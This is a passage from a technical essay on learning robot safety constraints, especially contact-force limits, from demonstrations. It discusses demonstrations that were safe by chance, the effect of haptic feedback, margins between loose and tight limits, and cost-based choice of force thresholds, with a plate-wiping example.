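A limit on any of these quantities separates the first two rows, but the rules give different results for the others. With a force limit of 10 newtons, the robot may use the scraper gently but must not press harder with the cloth. A ban on steel rules out the scraper but lets the robot press harder with the cloth. An impulse limit of 20 newton-seconds allows both, and a pressure limit allows or forbids the gentle scraper depending on where it lies between 2.25 and 240 kilopascals. Repeating the demonstration wouldn't show which rule or limit is correct.

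*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a recent method chooses its variables. The method learns constraints from video with depth information, and describes the scene by the centre of each object and by keypoints, which are a few distinctive points on each object. In its general form, it covers two kinds of constraint. One keeps a keypoint at least a certain distance from an object's centre. The other keeps the line between two keypoints aligned with one of three fixed directions, for example so that a cup stays upright.

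The method selects among these candidates as follows:

1. Software outlines the objects, picks keypoints on them and tracks them through the video.
2. A neural network learns how the points move in response to commands.
3. A solver adjusts the thresholds of all candidates together so that the demonstrations come as close as possible to satisfying the KKT conditions.
4. The method discards every candidate whose threshold the demonstrations never reached. It then loosens each remaining one slightly and solves the problem again. If this hardly worsens the fit, it discards that candidate too.

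The last step is a sensible way to keep accidental constraints from restricting the robot. In one test, an arm carried a cup around an obstacle without tilting it more than 30 degrees. All 1,000 simulated plans and all 5 plans on a real KUKA arm avoided the obstacle and satisfied the learned constraints. The estimated clearance was off by 3 cm in simulation and 4.5 cm on the real arm. A method that learned only a reward from the same keypoints avoided the obstacle in 2.1% of the simulated trials. With a simulated rope, which is harder to predict, Qiu and colleagues' method avoided the obstacle in 92% of trials.

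However, the method can only choose from the list it starts with, which contains distances and angles but no forces, pressures or materials. For the demonstrations by human hands, Qiu and colleagues also specified which relations applied in each stage of the task, such as keeping a mug upright while moving it. The method found the thresholds and when the stages changed.

Adding force and pressure to the list would not be enough. The two are proportional as long as the person uses the same cloth, so if the method loosened the force limit, the pressure limit would explain the demonstration just as well, and vice versa. Testing the limits one at a time could therefore remove either or both.

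Competing explanations can fit a demonstration almost equally well. In a simulated knot-tying task, Qiu and colleagues let the method choose between three possible sequences of constraints. It picked the right one, but the remaining error in the KKT conditions was less than 1% lower than for the closest wrong sequence (5.206 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 5.24 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.27 × 10⁻⁵ for the two wrong ones).

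A better way to separate the variables is to choose tasks in which they don't change together. One could give the person a cloth with half the area. If she limits pressure, she will reduce the force from 9 newtons to 4.5, and if she limits force, she will stay at 9. But this shows only which variable she limits, so if she wrongly believes that force is what cracks plates, the robot will learn to limit force too.

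### What a video of a hand leaves out

With video, the robot would also have to work out the force from positions. The arm and plate in the earlier example together give way by one millimetre for every 20 newtons, so pressing with 9 newtons moves the cloth by less than half a millimetre. The smallest clearance error that Qiu and colleagues report is 4.2 millimetres, for a real arm placing a hammer on a shelf. That is accurate enough for avoiding an obstacle, but the same error in the depth of the cloth would correspond to 84 newtons.

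A hand has no motor commands to record, so when Qiu and colleagues use human videos, they model the hand as a point that moves freely in space and reconstruct the commands from its motion. In a model like this, a hand resting on a plate and a hand pushing down on it with 50 newtons are identical as long as neither moves, so the reconstructed demonstration would look the same if the force limit changed.

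Even if the forces were known, a hand and a gripper make contact differently. Four fingertips, each with a contact area of 1 square centimetre, spread the force over a hundred times the area of the steel finger's corner in the earlier example, which makes the pressure a hundred times lower. Soft skin also cushions impacts, and a person who feels a glass start to tip can pull back. A gripper may therefore do damage with a touch that would be harmless from a hand. Conversely, people avoid touching a hot pan or the edge of a knife to protect their skin, and a robot that copies this may refuse contact that would not harm steel.

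Guiding the robot's own arm, with a force sensor at the tool, avoids most of these problems, and instrumented tongs like those of Subramani and colleagues avoid some. Both take more effort than filming someone in a kitchen. Video can still show which objects people touch, in what order and from which side, so a robot could learn these from video and learn its force limits from fewer recordings made with a sensor.

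## Demonstrations that were safe by chance

Even a perfect force recording shows only that one plate survived one press. The inference methods described so far treat that survival as proof that the press was acceptable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) defines inverse constraint learning as starting from safe expert trajectories, and Zhang and colleagues' method (October 2026) assumes that experts satisfy the constraint with probability 1.

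With contact, this premise can fail because harm is random, and the same press can leave one plate whole and break the next. It can also fail because the harm is delayed, like a bruise that appears the next day, or too small to see, like a hairline crack. Finally, it can fail because nobody chose the force, as when a remote operator can't feel what the arm is pressing on.

### What a row of unbroken plates proves

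Suppose that pressing with 25 newtons breaks a plate 5% of the time. The chance that 20 demonstrations with that force all leave the plate whole is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so more than a third of such data sets would contain no sign that the force is dangerous.

More safe demonstrations lower the plausible risk, but slowly. If no plate breaks in *n* independent presses, the highest risk *p* consistent with the data at 95% confidence is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

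| Harmless presses in a row | Highest risk per press still open | Plates broken in 1,000 presses at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A robot that presses on three plates a day makes 1,000 presses in less than a year. It could break about 50 plates in that time even if all 60 demonstrations it learned from were harmless. Singh and colleagues set their force limits from 50 demonstrations per task, far fewer than the 3,000 needed to lower the bound on breakage to one plate in a thousand.

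The table also assumes that the risk of cracking is independent for each press. But the risk may depend on the plate, with one plate in twenty having a flaw that makes it crack at 25 newtons. If the demonstrator wipes the same plate 60 times, there is a 95% chance that it has no flaw and survives every press. Those 60 recordings provide no more evidence about other plates than a single recording would.

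### One lucky press can remove a limit

Scobee and Sastry state that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it perfectly, and that otherwise it may learn a less restrictive set of constraints. This is because their likelihood is zero for any constraint that forbids something a demonstrator did. In the kitchen example, five runs past the sponge favoured a ban on touching the glass by about 450 to 1. If the arm brushes the glass on a sixth run and the glass stays upright, the likelihood of the ban drops to zero, and no number of later runs past the sponge can raise it again.

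The methods of Chou et al., Cho et al. and Kim et al. have the same weakness, since they too reject any constraint that a single demonstration breaks. Anwar et al. list the restriction to hard constraints as a limitation of their work.

Neural networks trained on an average loss should be a little less affected by an occasional bad step. Zhang and colleagues add a squared penalty to the loss whenever a demonstrated step breaks the learned constraint. One bad step among 50,000 adds little to the average, so the network could leave it outside the permitted region. But if hard presses are common in the data, the penalty will push the network to allow them.

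If no demonstration may break a force limit, the inferred limit must be at least the largest force recorded, so it can only rise as data are added. Suppose a demonstrator's peak forces follow a normal distribution with a mean of 9 newtons and a standard deviation of 3. The expected maximum is 13.6 newtons after 10 demonstrations, 16.5 after 100 and 18.7 after 1,000, even though she wipes the same way and the plate is no stronger. Extra data therefore increase the permissive error here, whereas they usually improve an estimate.

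### Damage that the recording misses

A demonstration that left a hairline crack was unsafe, although it looks safe in the recording. Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues (2023) show how easily this happens in *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function*. They had six physicians use a remotely controlled robot called Saroa to move 20 grains of puffed rice from one side of a box to the other. Saroa's hand controller can reproduce the grip force of the forceps, and the researchers switched this function on and off without telling the physicians.

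Under an electron microscope, most of the grains moved without feedback had forceps marks on their surfaces, while those moved with feedback had none. The researchers described the damage but did not quantify it because it varied too much. A camera over the box would have recorded much the same successful transfers in both conditions, and a constraint learner would have treated all the grips as acceptable.

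Damage can also add up. Suppose each 25-newton press lengthens a crack slightly, and the plate breaks on the 500th press. Twenty demonstrations, each with one such press, together use up 4% of the plate's life. A robot that presses this hard ten times per wash would break a new plate on the 50th wash.

Using a different plate for each demonstration helps the demonstrator find hidden flaws, but then she doesn't press any plate often enough to reveal accumulating damage, such as a growing crack. If she uses only one plate, she may see the crack but will learn little about flaws in the others. The alternative is to inspect the plates afterwards and attach the findings to the recordings. People washed or massaged by a robot can also be checked afterwards, since a bruise may appear only after the recording has ended.

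### Forces that nobody chose

Remote control is the most common source of demonstrations in research on forceful manipulation, used in 36% of the works that *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* reviews. Operators who can't feel the contact may press much harder than they otherwise would.

Ueda and colleagues measured how hard six physicians gripped puffed rice using the same robot, with and without feedback that let them feel the grip. The average force was 2.14 newtons without feedback and 0.63 newtons with it, and all six physicians used less force with feedback. The highest individual average was 2.83 newtons without feedback and 1.00 newtons with it, so a limit set at the highest average would have been almost three times as high without feedback.

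Four of the physicians also dissected pig lungs with the robot. When they separated the lobes without feedback, their average forces all fell between 2.90 and 3.08 newtons, and Ueda and colleagues recorded little variation within each run. With feedback, their averages fell between 1.04 and 2.10 newtons. The close agreement without feedback probably came from how the forceps close, not from a shared judgment about lung tissue, but a constraint learner would interpret it as a precise limit set by careful experts. Consistency across demonstrators is therefore weak evidence that they chose the force.

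The effect appears in more than one robot. *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) combined 56 studies comparing surgical robots with and without haptic (touch) feedback. Feedback reduced average force by 0.83 standard deviations and peak force by 0.69. If forces are normally distributed, the reduction in average force means that about 80% of operators with feedback press more gently than the average operator without it.

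The benefit depended on experience. The reduction was 0.98 standard deviations for people without surgical training, but 0.15 and not statistically significant for experts. Some researchers think experts can judge force by watching how tissue deforms. A plate hardly bends before it cracks, so an expert handling one may not have this advantage.

A comparison with bare hands supports the same conclusion. In *Multi-Modal Haptic Feedback for Grip Force Reduction in Robotic Surgery*, six people moved pegs by hand with an average grip force of 0.88 newtons, while 15 people who used a surgical robot without feedback averaged 2.78 newtons. This comparison is less exact than the one with puffed rice because the two groups were made up of different people.

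Not every kind of feedback reliably lowers contact forces. *Can you feel the force just right?* tested vibration feedback in training for minimally invasive surgery with 57 participants. In a peg-transfer task, peak forces did not differ significantly between the feedback conditions overall, although one condition lowered them among students. Bergholz and colleagues found no study of vibration feedback in their sample that reported forces.

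When researchers collect training data for robots, they often measure success instead of force. In *ViHaTeleop*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave operators vibrating rings that signal how far a robot's fingertips are pressed in. Nine participants succeeded at moving an egg 66.7% of the time without the rings and 80.0% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.172). For a potato chip, the rate rose only from 46.7% to 48.9%. These figures don't show how hard anyone gripped the objects that survived.

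*ACE-F* (Yan, Fu et al., 2025) compared a remote-control device that has force feedback with Gello, which lacks it. When users wiped marker off a real ceramic dish, every attempt succeeded with both devices. But in a simulated mopping task, the peak force was 7.2 times the average with Gello and 4.6 times the average with the force-feedback device. The devices also differ mechanically, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Even with feedback, a limit set at the peak would be several times the force that users normally applied.

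In some data sets, the recorded force reflects an engineer's decision. For *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), the researchers preset two force limits and showed the operator a warning image that grew brighter as the forces approached them, reaching full brightness at 80% of each limit. The warning helps the operator to be gentle, but a limit inferred from the demonstrations would mostly reproduce the researchers' own numbers, perhaps reduced by a fifth. *Force-Modulated Dexterity* (2026) describes a controller that lets the robot yield above a set force, so a limit inferred from its demonstrations would similarly reflect that setting.

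Software can also add force after the person has finished demonstrating. When the arm failed to complete a task while replaying a hand-guided recording, Li and colleagues ran the motion again with the previous position error added to the command, which made the arm push harder. This correction therefore determined the force on the sanitizer pump in the replay, even though a person had originally pressed the pump with a force she could feel.

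Control interfaces can also make inferred constraints too conservative. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies competent demonstrators whose interface forces them into slow, segmented motions. An inference method could mistake these motions for obedience to a constraint. A robot trained on demonstrations from a single joystick may therefore both move too cautiously past the glass and press too hard on the plate.

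### What disappears with the failed runs

People who collect demonstrations usually want successful ones. *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026) reports that 85 of 100 attempts to assemble gears succeeded without force and tactile feedback, and 93 with it. It also notes that operators without feedback often gripped too hard or used excessive insertion forces. An attempt with too much force can still count as a success if the gears end up in place.

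Keeping only the successful demonstrations removes evidence about harm, though it makes sense for teaching a skill. Suppose a demonstrator presses with 9 newtons in 80 runs and with 25 newtons in 20 runs, and one of the harder presses breaks the plate. If the researchers discard that run, the 19 remaining presses at 25 newtons are all harmless. Evidence from near misses is also lost, because a glass that tilts, wobbles and settles receives the same label as one that the arm never touched.

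Scobee and Sastry describe this selection mathematically. They assume that whoever supplied the demonstrations chose recordings consistent with the constraints, so outcomes that break them never appear. If action *a* in state *s* leads to a forbidden outcome with probability *p*(*s*, *a*), the policy that an observer sees in the recordings is

$$\pi_{\text{seen}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(1-p(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,\big(1-p(s,a')\big)}$$

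where π is what the demonstrator really does and the sum covers the actions that the constraint permits. In the example, 25 newtons has a true share of 20% and a breakage risk of 5%, while 9 newtons never breaks anything. The share of hard presses in the surviving recordings is 0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8), or 19.2%.

The broken plates therefore change the recordings only by lowering the share of hard presses from 20% to 19.2%. To detect this difference reliably, an observer would need more than 9,000 recordings and would have to know the true share from some other source. Scobee and Sastry state that their adjusted probabilities describe the selected demonstrations, not how the world behaves.

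A simple remedy is to keep the failed runs, or at least to record their forces and outcomes. One broken plate in 20 hard presses is direct evidence of a risk around 5%. Outcomes need to be more specific than "failed". Of the 45 attempts to move a potato chip without vibration feedback, 24 failed, but a chip that breaks suggests a looser grip and one that slips suggests a tighter one.

### Allowing for slips and for chance

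The observer can instead allow for imperfect demonstrations. For example, it might assume that on one run in twenty the demonstrator forgets about the glass and chooses as if nothing were forbidden. With the rewards used earlier, five runs past the sponge then favour a ban on touching the glass by about 380 to 1. A sixth run that brushes the glass lowers this to 19 to 1, whereas the strict method would have dropped the ban. A second brush would make the evidence roughly even.

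This works because brushing the glass is rare for someone who knows about it. But an operator who can't feel the plate may press too hard on most of her runs. The model would then treat the hard presses as normal behaviour, since its assumed slip rate is only one in twenty. Raising that rate doesn't solve the problem, because a demonstrator who ignores a limit most of the time behaves much like one who has no limit.

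*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the likelihood method to actions with uncertain results. Its chance constraint permits an action only if the probability of reaching a dangerous state *x* in the next step is at most a threshold ψ(*x*). A threshold of 0 rules out any risk of reaching that state, and a threshold of 1 imposes no restriction.

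The method infers how much risk the demonstrator tolerates. For each dangerous state, it sets the threshold at the highest risk she accepted in any demonstration, unless this would leave some state without a permitted action. Suppose the observer knows that a press has a 0.5% chance of breaking the plate at 15 newtons, 5% at 25 and 12% at 30. If she never pressed harder than 15 newtons, the threshold is 0.5%, and pressing at 25 newtons is forbidden. If she had pressed at 25 newtons once, the threshold would be 5%.

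This is an improvement because the result no longer depends on luck. A 25-newton press counts as a 5% risk whether or not the plate broke. But the threshold can only rise as demonstrations are added, like a limit set at the largest force. It also applies to each step separately, so it would permit twenty presses with a 5% risk each, although together they break a plate 64% of the time.

The method also requires the risks to be known in advance, and for most plates they aren't. An observer who estimated them from recordings without any breaks would put the risk near zero and permit the press. The method also assumes that the demonstrator knew the risk and accepted it, which is not true of an operator who couldn't feel the force. McPherson and colleagues suggest that future work should account for how people actually judge probabilities.

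McPherson and colleagues tested the method with 100 demonstrations in a simulated grid, where a tenth of all moves went in a random wrong direction. The first five constraints the method chose were correct, but the sixth was not. They fixed the threshold at 0.25 for every state instead of learning it. A demonstrator who aimed at a cell usually had a 0.9 probability of reaching it, and a probability of about 0.014 of slipping into any particular neighbouring cell instead. The test therefore shows that the method can distinguish deliberate moves from accidents, but not whether it could distinguish a tolerated risk of 1% from one of 5%, which is the kind of difference that matters for plates.

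Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability for each possible constraint instead of choosing the single best one. They report that this works with suboptimal demonstrations and in random environments. A robot could use these probabilities to avoid contact that is only probably acceptable. However, a demonstration can be suboptimal without violating a constraint, for example by taking a slow path around both the sponge and the glass. The reported result therefore doesn't guarantee that the method can handle demonstrations that do violate one, such as a faster path that brushes the glass.

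*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) deals with violations more directly. Its method accepts demonstrations that violate constraints to different degrees, provided that someone sorts them into ranked groups. For the puffed rice, someone could rank the demonstrations by checking the grains for marks under the electron microscope. Without an inspection or a force sensor, the person sorting the recordings can tell only that the transfers succeeded.

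*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) replaces the hard constraint with a penalty for violating it. A single hard press in the demonstrations then lowers the estimated penalty but doesn't remove it. However, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

Work from 2026 on imperfect or varied demonstrators mostly addresses other problems. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) separates the constraints that all experts share from each expert's preferences. This could help if one person wipes hard to save time and another wipes gently to save effort, but not if both press harder than the plate can safely take. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators to learn a reward, not a constraint.

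Measuring confidence does not solve this problem either. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues attach a measure of confidence to the learned constraints so that users can decide whether to rely on them. But if every recorded press at 25 newtons happened to be harmless, more such recordings can only make a learner more confident that 25 newtons is allowed.

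When nobody has recorded any harm, the data may not show whether a plate withstands 25 newtons every time or breaks 5% of the time. Twenty harmless presses favour the stronger plate by less than 3 to 1, because the weaker one would survive all twenty with probability 0.36. If the researchers have also removed broken plates from the data, even thousands of recordings add almost nothing. Plates are cheap enough that researchers can press on a few dozen spares with increasing force until they crack, but they cannot do that with a one-of-a-kind wine glass or a person's skin.

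## Setting a margin between too loose and too tight

When nobody can press on an object until it breaks, someone still has to decide which undemonstrated forces the robot may use. Suppose the arm has only two force settings for wiping the plate, 9 and 15 newtons, and the demonstrator always chooses 9, although 15 would be faster. If the premises of inverse constraint learning hold, the force limit is at least 9 newtons and below 15, but we can't infer from the demonstrations whether 12 newtons is acceptable.

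One default is to allow everything until evidence shows that it is forbidden. The robot may then press with any force below 15 newtons, because this is the smallest constraint that explains the data. The opposite default is to forbid everything until evidence shows that it is acceptable, which limits the robot to 9 newtons. If the plate cracks at 11 newtons, the first default leads to a permissive error. If it cracks at 14, the second leads to a conservative error, and the robot leaves behind any dirt that takes 12 newtons to remove.

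A robot follows the first default if it avoids only the states that the 2018 method of Chou and colleagues can prove unsafe. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) keeps undecided states separate, marking a state as guaranteed safe or unsafe only if every constraint that fits the demonstrations classifies it the same way. For the plate, this leaves the range between 9 and 15 newtons undecided.

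An unusually high reward can be a sign that a constraint is too loose. Zhang and colleagues tested Counterfactual KKT in simulated mazes. In one of them, a planner that knew the true obstacle scored −58.2 and was in violation 1.8% of the time because it clipped corners. The planner scored −45.8 with the constraint learned by ICSDICE, but was in violation 17.4% of the time. With Counterfactual KKT, it scored −55.6 and was in violation 4.2% of the time. The higher scores came at least partly from shortcuts through the obstacle.

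### Staying where the demonstrator has been

Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018) adopted the second default in *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*. They wanted surgical robots to avoid pulling too hard on tissue, but that limit is hard to specify without a complex tissue model. Skilled operators rarely or never stretch tissue that far, so a robot could stay within the limit by avoiding anything unlike the recorded demonstrations.

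Their method uses a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns from examples of only one class, here the demonstrated states. With the Gaussian kernel they chose, its decision function has the form

$$g(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}-\rho$$

The *x*ᵢ are demonstrated states, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ. A state *x* counts as inside the demonstrated region if *g* is positive. The number γ determines how far the region extends beyond the data. Lee and colleagues used γ = 5 in simulation, which means a demonstrated state's influence falls to 37% at a distance of 0.45. Someone has to choose γ, as with the distance threshold in positive-unlabeled learning.

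The classifier also excludes a small share of the demonstrated states as outliers, about 5% in the simulation, which can rule out contact that the task requires. For example, if the force takes a tenth of a second to rise from zero to 8 newtons when the cloth lands, the landing makes up only 1% of a 10-second recording, and the classifier may leave it out. If it does, a robot that has to stay inside the learned region could never put the cloth on the plate. Lee and colleagues noticed this problem with states that every demonstration passes through briefly, and trained a separate classifier for each time step. This helps most when the recordings are aligned in time.

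While *g* is large compared with the next movement, the robot follows its learned policy. Near the edge of the region, it makes a tiny random movement and checks whether *g* rises. If *g* doesn't rise, the robot takes a small step in the opposite direction. These steps shrink to zero at the edge, so a robot that can't recover stops.

Lee and colleagues prove that the robot never breaks the constraint if two main conditions hold. The learned region must contain no unsafe state, and the state must never change by more than a fixed multiple of the command. A tipping glass violates the second condition, since a very small push can make it fall over.

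In a simulated task, an arm had to push a cylinder to a goal without entering two forbidden regions. Averaged over different amounts of training data, the method reduced collisions by 83%, but it completed the task only 65% as often as the unprotected policy. In a second task, a real da Vinci surgical robot had to follow a line on gauze while a platform moved the gauze. Straying more than 4 millimetres from the line counted as a collision, and neither experiment measured force. The method reduced collisions from 76% to 12% of runs and raised completions from 24% to 52%, while the remaining 36% of runs stopped early. Caution reduced completions in the first task but increased them in the second, where the unprotected policy usually failed.

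### How wide should the envelope be?

A simpler version of the second default records the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019), in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, did this separately for each subtask of a surgical procedure. They point out that a surgeon can pull too gently and leave a knot loose, or pull too hard and snap the thread. For the plate, limits set this way would require zero force during the approach and 8 to 9 newtons during wiping.

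Yasar and colleagues used positions and the gripper's opening angle instead of force in their experiment. Five people new to the controls provided ten recordings of a robot moving blocks, a stand-in for removing dead tissue. The researchers then replayed the motions with artificial faults and used video to determine whether a failure followed. They compared the recorded envelope with one with a margin of one standard deviation.

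| Simulated failure | Margin | Failures predicted | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | None | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Sudden jump | One standard deviation | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Dropped block | None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
| Dropped block | One standard deviation | 6 of 6 | 1 of 10 |

The margin made the monitor useless for sudden jumps but hardly affected its performance on dropped blocks. The numbers are small, but they suggest a margin that works for one kind of failure may not work for another.

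The envelopes also depend on recognising the current subtask. The detected subtasks overlapped with the true ones by about 75%, and the method recognised one transition 76 frames late. With a similar delay in the counter task, the zero-force rule for the approach would still apply when the cloth touched the counter, and the robot would treat the contact it needs as a violation.

### Mixing safe behaviours

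Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, consider whole behaviours instead of single states. They describe each demonstrated policy π*ᵢ by a list of features, such as speed or time spent in certain places, added up over a run with discounting and averaged over many runs. We can write this list as **f**(π). The safe set contains every policy whose features are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones:

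$$S=\Big\{\pi:\ \mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i^*),\quad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1\Big\}$$

Every policy in this set is guaranteed to satisfy the true constraints. The proof requires each cost to be a weighted sum of the features, with a budget on its expected total. If two demonstrated policies have total costs *J*₁ and *J*₂, both within a budget ξ, then any mixture of them has total cost λ*J*₁ + (1 − λ)*J*₂, which is also at most ξ. The guarantee holds even if the demonstrators did not act optimally.

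Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set would be safe without further assumptions about, for example, the demonstrators' rewards or the form of the constraint. For any policy outside the set, some constraint fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

The guarantee depends on the demonstrations being safe, which Lindner and colleagues name as a main limitation. If one demonstrator occasionally presses hard enough to crack a plate, the set includes her behaviour and every mixture of it with the other demonstrators' behaviour. Estimating the averages also takes a lot of data. With three features, one constraint, five demonstrated policies and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula requires about 690 recordings of each policy to keep the excess cost below 1% of its maximum with 95% certainty.

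They tested the method on grids and in a driving simulator, neither of which involved contact. The policies it found were safe, and with about 200 demonstrations the simulated car also earned a high reward. When the safe set was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy in it. The car then stood still before the intersection, and an arm with the same fallback would never touch the plate.

This guarantee does not automatically cover peak force. Suppose one demonstrator wipes with a steady 5 newtons and another with a steady 9, and the only feature is average force. A robot that copies one of them at random for each plate never exceeds 9 newtons. But a robot that alternates between 0 and 14 newtons averages 7, so it is also in the safe set, even if the plate cracks at 12. The theorem doesn't apply because peak force is not a weighted sum of average forces.

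We could limit peak force by adding a feature that counts the time steps above 10 newtons. This count is zero in every demonstration, so it must be zero for every policy in the set. But we would have to choose the 10-newton threshold by hand. If we instead added a separate counter for each whole-newton threshold, the set would exclude any policy that exceeds the demonstrated maximum of 9 newtons, which is the second default again.

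Averaging the controller's settings instead of the features can be even worse. Many arms press like a spring whose target lies below the surface, so the force is the stiffness times the target's depth. A stiffness of 200 newtons per metre with a target 40 millimetres deep gives 8 newtons, and so does a stiffness of 2,000 with a target 4 millimetres deep. Averaging the two gives 1,100 newtons per metre and 22 millimetres, which produce 24.2 newtons, three times the force of either demonstration. Lindner and colleagues do not average settings, but a policy trained to imitate both demonstrations might.

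### Attaching a confidence level

The methods above build caution into the shape of a region. Subramanian and colleagues instead let the user choose how certain to be that the learned constraint is at least as tight as the true one. They interpret a trajectory's feasibility as the share of people who would judge it safe. Limited data leave this share uncertain, so they describe it with a beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions. At 90% confidence, the method uses the value that the true share exceeds with 90% probability, whereas earlier methods used the mean.

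If *n* demonstrations count in favour of a trajectory and none count against it, the mean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and the value at 90% confidence is 0.1^(1/(*n* + 1)).

| Demonstrations in favour | Mean | Value at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

With few demonstrations, the cautious value is much lower than the mean, so the constraint is tight, but it loosens as evidence accumulates. In the actual method, a neural network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and computes how much that demonstration counts for or against the trajectory.

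The user also sets the minimum reward the robot must earn. If the best policy under the cautious constraint earns less than that, the user can collect more demonstrations and repeat the process, or accept a lower confidence level. In the plate example, a robot limited to 6 newtons would leave the plates dirty, a sign that it needs more demonstrations.

Subramanian and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots and on highway driving, with limits on position, speed and distance. At 70% confidence, the share of runs that broke the true constraint fell below 30% for every simulated robot except a balancing pendulum. For a walking robot, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. With confidence held at 80%, reward increased as demonstrations rose from 100 to 300. Subramanian and colleagues do not claim to prevent violations altogether, and they assume the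 demonstrators never make mistakes.

More demonstrations help only if the uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that Xu and Liu (2024) add a training term to measure this kind of uncertainty. The term compares the overall uncertainty about a trajectory with each candidate model's uncertainty. If one model gives a 100% chance that 12 newtons is acceptable and another gives 0%, more data could show which is right. If both give 50%, they already agree, and more data may not help.

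Xu and Liu also generate varied trajectories from the existing data and the task's reward, and add them to the training set. This can make the model more consistent, but a generated 12-newton press is not a new measurement of the plate's strength. Zhang and colleagues add that both this method and that of Subramanian and colleagues still need the robot to try actions during training, which here would mean pressing on the plate.

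### Which demonstration to ask for next

A robot that needs more data should ask for demonstrations that would tell it something new. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose them with a Gaussian process, a model that gives both an estimate of the constraint and its uncertainty at every point. Their method repeats four steps:

1. It draws several plausible constraints from the model.
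2. On the boundary of each, it finds the point where the model is least certain.
3. It chooses a start and a goal so that the best permitted path between them should run along the boundary at that point.
4. It adds the new demonstrations to the data and updates the model.

For a simulated vehicle and three obstacle shapes, the learned constraints classified 99.6% to 100% of test points correctly, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% when the starts and goals were chosen at random. For a quadcopter, the figures were 99.2% and 94.2%. The method also made fewer errors than random starts and goals did on a real seven-jointed arm. All the constraints were obstacles to avoid, and in simulation an optimiser that was given the constraints generated the demonstrations.

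For the plate, the equivalent would be to ask the demonstrator to clean off dirt that she would want to use 12 newtons to remove. This works only if she knows how much force the plate can withstand, since she would be working close to the point where it might break.

A robot that explores without a demonstrator faces the same danger, because the contacts it knows least about are often the ones people avoided as too risky. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how far a learner may depart from a safe starting distribution, so that the risk of a violation stays at a chosen level. The method kept to that level on three recorded datasets, one of them on robot arm motion, and in some cases learned more accurately than an unrestricted learner. The constraints were artificial and did not involve contact, but the same approach might let a robot increase its force gradually from 9 newtons.

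### What a broken plate costs

A confidence level does not take into account what each error costs. To choose a force limit θ for the plate, we can instead minimise the expected loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=p_{\text{break}}(\theta)\,C_{\text{break}}+p_{\text{unwiped}}(\theta)\,C_{\text{unwiped}}$$

Suppose a broken plate costs $10, and an unwiped one costs 50 cents because someone has to wash it by hand. The arm always presses up to its force limit. Most plates need 8 newtons, but some have dried food that needs more.

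| Force limit | Chance of breaking the plate | Chance of leaving it unwiped | Expected loss per plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 N | 0% | 100% | 50.0 cents |
| 9 N | 0.02% | 20% | 10.2 cents |
| 12 N | 0.1% | 8% | 5.0 cents |
| 15 N | 0.5% | 3% | 6.5 cents |
| 25 N | 5% | 0.5% | 50.3 cents |

The best of these limits is 12 newtons. Raising the limit from 9 to 12 adds 0.8 cents in breakage costs and saves 6 cents in hand washing. Raising it again to 15 adds 4 cents in breakage and saves only 2.5 cents in washing.

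The 6-newton limit blocks contact that the task requires, and its expected loss is almost the same as that of the 25-newton limit, which breaks one plate in twenty. A test that counts only damage would still give the 6-newton limit a perfect score, because it never breaks a plate.

The best force limit depends on the object. For a $100 plate, the expected loss is 12 cents at 9 newtons and 14 cents at 12 newtons, so the lower limit is better. For a plate worth more than $2,000, even 9 newtons is too risky, and a person should wash it. Touching the wine glass has no benefit, so its limit should be zero.

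By the same calculation, a confidence level of 80% may be far too low. If the remaining 20% meant that one plate in five would break, breakage would cost an expected $2 per plate, four times the cost of leaving a plate dirty. At the best limit in the table, 99.9% of plates stay intact.

Like a penalty, this rule allows some harm in exchange for clean plates. If people could be hurt, one would first have to rule out every limit that could injure someone, then apply the calculation to the remaining limits.

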